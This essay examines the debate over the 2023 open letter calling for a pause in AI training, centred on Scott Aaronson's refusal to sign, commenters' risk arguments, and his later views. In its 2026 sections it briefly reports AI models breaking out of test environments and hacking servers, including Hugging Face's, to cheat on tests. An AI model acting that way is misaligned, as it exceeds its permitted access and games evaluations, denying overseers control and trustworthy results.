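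In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus defended signing the letter. He wrote that language models could "rip apart our social fabric" and gave four reasons: very rapid and widespread deployment, corporate irresponsibility, a lack of regulation, and the models' unreliability. A smarter GPT-5 might well be more reliable, but it wouldn't fix the other three problems, so Marcus can reject step 4 without contradicting himself. However, his reasons make a better case for Barak's restrictions on deployment than for the letter's main demand, a pause in training.

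### Whom the charge fits

Even Marcus fits the charge only loosely. He called the models mediocre and unreliable, which is much milder than calling them worthless. In an interview that the Taipei Times (2023) published in June, he said, "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now." He was more worried that people were building systems they couldn't control very well. Ernest Davis, whom Aaronson mentions alongside him, also signed the letter, but Marcus's essays give only Marcus's reasons for signing.

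Other signatories had never mocked GPT. Gabriele answered the fourth question with "Never done that" (comment 92). Yevgeny Liokumovich had found every GPT extremely impressive, and thought it irresponsible to expose children to the risks of a scaling race "just to spite some ignorant smug people" (comment 76). Bengio explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had signed because progress had unexpectedly accelerated to the point where a machine could trick people into thinking they were talking to a person. He probably would not have signed a year earlier. These replies show that Aaronson was arguing with only some of the signatories, but unlike the aeroplane and gun examples, they don't challenge his logic.

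Nobody counted how many signatories thought language models were both unimpressive and dangerous. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a small survey by two MIT students, is the closest thing to evidence. The students sent 143 emails, mostly to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. They worried about misinformation, a breakdown of trust, and what Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called "bad engineering". Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, had a low opinion of the technology but a sensible worry about it. He said that AI was nowhere near human cognition, but that in many jobs "it just needs to be good enough."

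The sample is small and self-selected, and Struckman and Kupiec didn't ask whether anyone had ridiculed GPT. But the charge applies only to people who both despise the technology and think it might end civilisation, and most respondents did not hold the second view. Damian complained that Aaronson had portrayed the many signatories who respected GPT's abilities, "probably the vast majority", as intellectually inconsistent. Aaronson does distinguish the sceptics from the Orthodox in his post, but he says very little about people who were neither.

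### The sceptics who refused to sign

Some of the best-known critics of language models rejected the letter. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru issued a statement on 31 March with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper, which the letter had cited. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes the harms of automated systems as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations who deploy those systems. The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Kapoor and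 Narayanan made a similar complaint in a post whose title called the letter misleading and its dangers "sci-fi".

Aaronson thought the split gave everyone "useful data". In comment 161 he described the letter as an olive branch from people worried about alignment and doom to people worried about ethics and bias, which Marcus and Davis had accepted and Bender, Gebru and Narayanan had rejected and denounced. That description is fair, and the letter does address both groups' concerns. But Bender and Gebru had a reason to refuse that he should have appreciated. They thought language models were overrated and warnings about superhuman machines were fantasy, so declining to sign such a warning was consistent by the standard of his own fourth question.

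Some readers were tired of the subject. Nick agreed with Aaronson about Marcus and the linguist Noam Chomsky, another prominent sceptic, but said that repeatedly bringing them up began to "feel like gloating" (comment 43). Jerome, more harshly, accused Aaronson of a dangerous obsession with "nerd vindication" against people who had made a bad prediction and since admitted it (comment 48).

Aaronson replied in comment 64 that the sceptics' views were overwhelmingly dominant in his academic world, so a discussion of safety couldn't begin until somebody had dealt with them. He also said that he, like most computer scientists, had failed to foresee how well deep learning would work at scale. He blamed the sceptics for not changing their minds when the evidence came in, rather than for their wrong predictions. Aaronson was closer to the truth than Jerome, at least about Marcus, who was writing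 that week that he hadn't changed. But a dispute among academics is weak evidence of why thousands of people signed the letter.

### The models of 2026

By 2026 it was hard to call language models unimpressive. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal test were dangerous because they were skilled, and OpenAI worried that its next model, Astra, would be a greater cybersecurity risk. This is evidence against the view that smarter models are safer across the board, which Aaronson had told Chirananthavat he didn't hold. Marcus's worry could still be right, because a model that can break into another company's systems may also make mistakes that its users fail to notice.

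## How much risk justifies a pause, and how Aaronson's view moved

Aaronson ended his post by comparing two scenarios. He could imagine a story in which training GPT-5 leads to the death of everyone on Earth, but he could equally imagine one in which GPT-5 saves the world from "various natural stupidities". He said he lacked the "Bayescraft" to see why the first was obviously 1,000 or 1,000,000 times likelier than the second. "Bayescraft" is a joking reference to Bayesian reasoning, in which people attach probabilities to their beliefs and revise them as evidence arrives.

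Aaronson was arguing against Yudkowsky's near-certainty. A commenter called Pat objected that Yudkowsky didn't need such lopsided odds, because 90 to 10 or even 50 to 50 would justify his plan (comment 4). Aaronson replied that Yudkowsky's probability of doom seemed to be 0.99 followed by a varying number of nines (comment 22). A 99.9 per cent chance of doom means odds of about 1,000 to 1, so the factor of 1,000 is less arbitrary than it looks. Aaronson added that when he thought concretely about GPT-4 and its plausible successors, the two stories seemed about equally likely or unlikely.

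This is a reasonable answer to someone who is sure of doom. But Aaronson made the point just before inviting readers to persuade him to sign, so several of them took it as the standard of proof they had to meet. That standard would be absurd, because nobody should need odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of doom, or even 50-50 odds, before taking precautions against it.

### Is doom the likelier story?

Some commenters took up Aaronson's challenge and tried to explain why AI was more likely to bring disaster than rescue. Daroc Alden (comment 18) pictured an AI's possible goals as directions in a space with a great many dimensions. Two random directions in such a space are almost always close to perpendicular, so an AI with a random goal would care about almost nothing that people care about. Colin Kennedy (comment 46) argued that one grumpy toddler can knock down blocks faster than a dozen others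 can stack them, and that if thousands of copies of a model are running, a single bad one might be enough to cause disaster.

Alden's argument depends heavily on the goal being random. Developers train language models on human writing and then correct them towards what people want, so the goal is hardly random. Earlier that month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson had made a related objection to the "orthogonality thesis", on which the Orthodox rely. It holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson said he believed at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

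Aaronson thought that learning tends to improve people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. His main example was the Second World War, which the more moral side won, he thought, partly because it attracted better scientists. One war between humans is weak evidence about machines. Aaronson admitted that a knowledgeable but murderous AI was possible, and denied only that it was "trivial".

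Kennedy's point about destruction is harder to answer. Andrei made a similar point in comment 119, comparing AI to a pill that doubles a person's IQ. He would give the pill only to moral people, because it is much easier to create a deadly virus than to make a vaccine and distribute it in time. Aaronson replied in comment 125 that if a safe pill turned ordinary people into the great mathematician John von Neumann, he would want everyone to have the chance to take it. He would find suppressing the pill "much more horrifying than its use", and would rely on the 95 per cent of von Neumanns who were basically good to foil the other 5 per cent.

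A commenter called fred pointed out that the real von Neumann had favoured a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union (comment 127). Phillip objected more generally that the good people presumably outnumbered the bad by 95 to 5 before anyone took the pill, so it gives them no new advantage and only makes the results more extreme (comment 147). Most people dislike that kind of gamble. Someone who owns one house won't usually bet it on a coin toss to win another, because losing their only house would hurt more than gaining a second would help.

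Phillip's argument works if the pill leaves the average outcome about the same. Aaronson presumably thought a world full of von Neumanns would be much better on average, which could make up for the extra risk. But he would still need some reason to expect the good von Neumanns to defend people as quickly as the bad ones could attack them, and Andrei doubted that they would.

### How small a risk is too large?

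Other critics disputed how much risk justifies a pause, rather than how likely doom is. Alex Olshevsky, who had signed the letter, distinguished two kinds of "AI doomerism" (comment 129). Strong doomers put the probability that AI will kill everyone at 90 per cent or more. Weak doomers think the chance of a very bad outcome is at least 0.1 per cent or so, or that it is hard to estimate but a reasonable share of the plausible futures are bad. Olshevsky then imagined an engineer who says that for every story in which a new bridge collapses, there is another in which it stays up, and argued that no modern society would build that bridge. Olshevsky concluded that Aaronson had the threshold backwards and should sign even if he thought doom a thousand times *less* likely than rescue.

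PaulP asked whether Aaronson would take his family on an aeroplane that might bring them everything they had ever wanted but had a 25 per cent chance of not landing (comment 154). PaulP thought the acceptable odds of extinction were "surely less than 0.1%", but wouldn't necessarily have signed the letter either, because China might not stop.

Damian compared AI with skydiving in comment 16. He took any risk of about 1 in 10,000 to himself and his family very seriously, and called it about 100 times more dangerous than a skydive. By his own figures it is only 20 times more dangerous, since he described skydiving as 99.9995 per cent safe, or one death in 200,000 jumps. The slip makes little difference to his argument. He also objected that skydivers choose to jump, whereas he felt that OpenAI was pushing him out of the aeroplane without his permission.

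Aaronson didn't reply to Olshevsky or PaulP in the thread, but his own published estimate strengthens their case. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he had put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent. That is 20 times the risk at which Olshevsky and PaulP wanted to act, and in a world of 8 billion people it amounts to 160 million expected deaths. He thought the race about as likely, or perhaps likelier, to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution". The first commenter on that post, Shmi, asked how extreme caution differed from regular caution.

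Aaronson had used the term "Faust parameter" for the probability of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his might be as high as 0.02. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), published five weeks before the post on the pause, he said he disagreed "for now" with people who wanted to shut everything down, largely out of "curiosity and wonder". Many people who share his curiosity would refuse to take a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe to satisfy it, especially since everyone else would have to take the same chance. Aaronson and his critics therefore disagreed about both how much risk there was and how much was worth taking.

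### What a pause would have to achieve

The bridge and aeroplane analogies are good arguments against ignoring a small chance of disaster, but they compare going ahead with not going ahead, whereas the signatories had asked for a delay. Postponing a dangerous flight by six months saves nobody unless the mechanics use the time to repair the aeroplane, and it does harm if the flight is carrying medicine. Robert Leigh made roughly that second objection in comment 192, where he answered Yudkowsky's fears for his daughter by asking how anyone dared to delay machines that might solve childhood cancers and malaria.

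A simple calculation, with numbers invented purely for illustration, makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, and a six-month pause removes one hundredth of that risk. The expected number of lives saved is:

8 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 = 800,000

About 30 million people die of all causes in six months. Suppose the pause also gives up a 10 per cent chance of preventing 10 per cent of those deaths. The expected number of lives lost is:

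30 million × 0.10 × 0.10 = 300,000

On these numbers the pause is worth it. But if the probability of doom stays the same and the pause removes only one thousandth of that risk, it saves 80,000 expected lives and still loses 300,000, so it does more harm than good.

To break even, the pause must remove about 1/267 of the risk. With Aaronson's estimate of 2 per cent, it would need to remove only about 1/533. With the 0.1 per cent that Olshevsky treated as enough to justify signing, it would need to remove about 1/27, or nearly 4 per cent, which is a lot to expect from six months. If a pause made AI more dangerous, for instance by giving the lead to less careful developers, a higher probability of doom would strengthen the case against pausing.

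The calculation gives no value to future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Including them could easily outweigh the harm of a short delay, but how much they should count is disputed. A commenter called Prefer Not to Say explicitly valued people alive now more than possible future ones (comment 6). The calculation also leaves out Olshevsky's second reason for signing, which was that an appeal from Turing Award winners would make the public take AI risk seriously. That benefit doesn't depend on what labs would do during the six months.

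Even if Aaronson's two stories are equally likely, comparing them doesn't settle the question either. Extinction is permanent, whereas a rescue delayed by six months will usually still work. This favours a pause, as long as it makes extinction less likely.

### Waiting for a tragedy

Aaronson also wrote in the post that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative AI model might push him into supporting a pause. He didn't say how many people would have to die, or how anyone would establish that the model was the cause.

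Ilio tested this almost immediately in comment 50, linking to a report of the Belgian chatbot user's suicide and calling the user "our first casualty". Ilio also jokingly accused Aaronson of a double standard, because Aaronson had never asked his wife for a mathematical proof that their children wouldn't kill everyone. Aaronson replied in the next comment that he wasn't asking for mathematical proofs of safety from AI either, but he didn't mention the suicide.

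Alexis Hunt had already objected to the trigger in comment 5. Hunt expected AI to cause few tragedies that anyone could properly attribute to it, but "a lot of statistics", which would be worse. Aaronson's own prediction from a few weeks earlier supports this objection. He had written that if civilisation ended, the survivors would still be able to argue about how much AI had contributed. If people couldn't agree on the cause of that, they would be unlikely to agree on the cause of a smaller disaster.

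Waiting for a tragedy is also useless if the first one kills everyone. A commenter called Christopher compared the problem to the first nuclear explosion, which some physicists had feared might ignite the atmosphere (comment 42). They checked with calculations rather than by setting off a small bomb, which was possible because they had a precise theory. Alignment researchers had no comparable theory, so Aaronson's trigger made sense only if he was right to expect smaller disasters first.

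### From quips to fire alarms

On 1 April, two days after the earlier post, Aaronson gave a more personal account of his indecision in *Quips are what I've got*. When people he considered smart and grounded confidently disagreed about the future of civilisation, he could switch between their views, as with the duck-rabbit drawing. He said he had no belief system at all for deciding questions as large as "whether the progress of AI should be paused or not". He recalled a scathing review from his student house at Cornell, in which a housemate complained that his clever quips at meetings "do not advance the meeting agenda at all". He added that anyone who disliked the new post could treat it as an April Fools' joke.

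Aaronson favoured continuing research in March, but by April he described himself as undecided. This reads as sincere, and it changes how to interpret his refusal to sign. But companies keep training models while people make up their minds. Tyson, in comment 16 under the new post, praised the humility but warned that this might be the last time a pause was practical, because once people depended on AI, stopping it would be like cutting off the power. That is a good reason for an undecided person to prefer a pause, if restarting AI research really is easier than stopping it later.

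On 16 April, in *AI safety*, Aaronson tried to say what he did want. He complained that people had taken him for someone who wasn't worried, when he was full of both worry and "metaworry", the fear that whatever he worried about would turn out to be the wrong thing. He sympathised with many of the letter's goals, but he thought people concerned with AI ethics and people concerned with alignment were arguing for a pause from opposite directions and hadn't yet converged on an argument he could wholeheartedly endorse.

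His disagreement with the alignment side was now more specific. He agreed a pause was urgently needed if their assumptions were right, but he thought people could presumably recognise a slightly dangerous AI before it was too late. The case for a pause therefore depended on whether there might be a "sharp turn", in which one version of GPT was fairly safe and the next suddenly threatened human existence. He didn't know how likely that was, and noted that even those who feared it expected the evidence beforehand to be inadequate. This explains the disagreement much better than the comparison between two stories, because it identifies a claim about AI development that would change his mind if he believed it.

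Aaronson also had practical objections to the letter. A pause might create an "overhang", meaning that capabilities held back could later jump faster than society could adapt. The signatories hadn't consulted the labs that would have to agree. And a limit set at GPT-4 seemed designed to hold OpenAI back while its competitors caught up, including Elon Musk, who was trying to build a rival chatbot. The last objection has some merit, but any limit set at the current frontier holds back whoever is ahead.

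Instead of the pause, Aaronson wanted people to agree on "fire alarms", events that would show that AI had become more dangerous, and to decide in advance how to respond to each. Two of his own had already gone off: students had used chatbots to cheat, and a depressed person had killed himself after talking to one. He listed five more:

- a chatbot imitates someone's writing style for fraud;
- a chatbot helps a hacker find security flaws that somebody then exploits;
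- a child dies because the parents followed a chatbot's wrong medical advice;
- an intelligence agency uses a chatbot to mass-produce propaganda;
- a chatbot helps a terrorist make weapons for an attack.

The list could help researchers decide what to do before a disaster as well as after one. If they could predict, by extrapolating from earlier models, that the next GPT would be capable of something on the list, they would have a clear case for delaying its release. They could also test for the behaviour in a closed environment first. This resembles Damian's suggestion of pausing until somebody could build a fire alarm, except that Aaronson would keep scaling in the meantime.

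Aaronson counted the suicide as an alarm that had gone off, but he still didn't support the pause. He also didn't say what the response should have been, which is a gap in the plan. He may have thought that one death was not the "major human tragedy" he had mentioned in March, which would make his position consistent, but he never explained the difference. Roger Schlafly predicted in comment 10 that people would get used to such deaths. He wrote that people had expected, several years earlier, that the first death caused by a self-driving car would end the whole project.

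Seth Finkelstein had a cleverer objection. In comment 4 he rewrote the five alarms with email, web searches and the Internet in place of the chatbot, and asked what people should have done about those. Aaronson's first question to the signatories had made the same point, and Finkelstein applied it to Aaronson's own alternative. Aaronson answered that the Internet had ended up mostly in the hands of large companies that respond somewhat to social pressure, and that the same might happen with AI. That prediction about who will control AI doesn't explain why these events should count as alarms for a chatbot but not for a search engine. He could have answered that an alarm need not stop a technology, only trigger a response suited to the harm, but that would make his proposal a plan for regulating AI rather than an alternative way of deciding when to pause it.

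### Aaronson in 2026

Over the next three years, Aaronson changed his mind most about what AI could do. In September 2025, he compared GPT-5 to a graduate student who made mistakes but could help an expert stuck on a proof. He thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (Aaronson, 2025). A year later, he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

Aaronson wrote that in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published on 15 September 2026. An OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, although mathematicians disputed how much credit belonged to people. He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists, himself included, used to say they would start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment, hacked websites together and solved Millennium Prize problems. All of that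 had now happened, so he summarised his position as a scream, written as three lines of the letter A.

Aaronson also conceded that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about "the greatest challenge facing civilization in our lifetimes". He agreed that directing AI towards human flourishing was the most important problem of the age, but he didn't adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty that everyone would die. He wrote that there was still "enormous uncertainty" about what the rest of people's lives would look like. In August, he had doubted that this was literally the last year anyone would be alive.

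The events described in the August post came closest to his old fire alarms. AI models were breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers by themselves, which goes well beyond helping a hacker find a flaw. Aaronson pointed out that they had done it to cheat on tests rather than for strange goals of their own, and that nobody had been killed. He hoped the world would take this warning more seriously than earlier ones. He didn't say what that would involve, which he had also left out of the plan in 2023.

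None of Aaronson's posts in his blog's "Fate of Humanity" category between 5 March and 15 September 2026 calls for a pause or argues against one. In March he reviewed *The AI Doc*, a documentary whose message he summarised as a call for voters to demand that politicians act, because technology leaders couldn't escape a race to the bottom on their own. He said he would have a hard time improving on that message. In June he condemned the Trump administration for using export controls to force Anthropic's new model, Fable, off the market, because he considered the crackdown arbitrary and punitive. He also accused Trump of neither slowing the race to dangerous AI nor trying to win it, but didn't say which he would have preferred.

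Aaronson's scream doesn't mean that he had come to support a pause. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI has more reason to want the risk reduced, but may still doubt that a pause would reduce it. In April 2023, Aaronson's main doubts were about a sudden jump in danger, an overhang and whether the labs would cooperate. He didn't return to them in these posts.

He did endorse a different open letter that September, in which twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, defended human understanding as the purpose of their subject. Aaronson acknowledged the criticism that the letter made no clear demand, but supported it because he shared the values it expressed. His reason was close to Jonathan Oppenheim's for signing the pause letter in 2023, although a halt to training is a much larger demand than a statement of values. Aaronson himself urged mathematicians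 who wanted to confront what was happening to follow dozens of their colleagues into alignment research.
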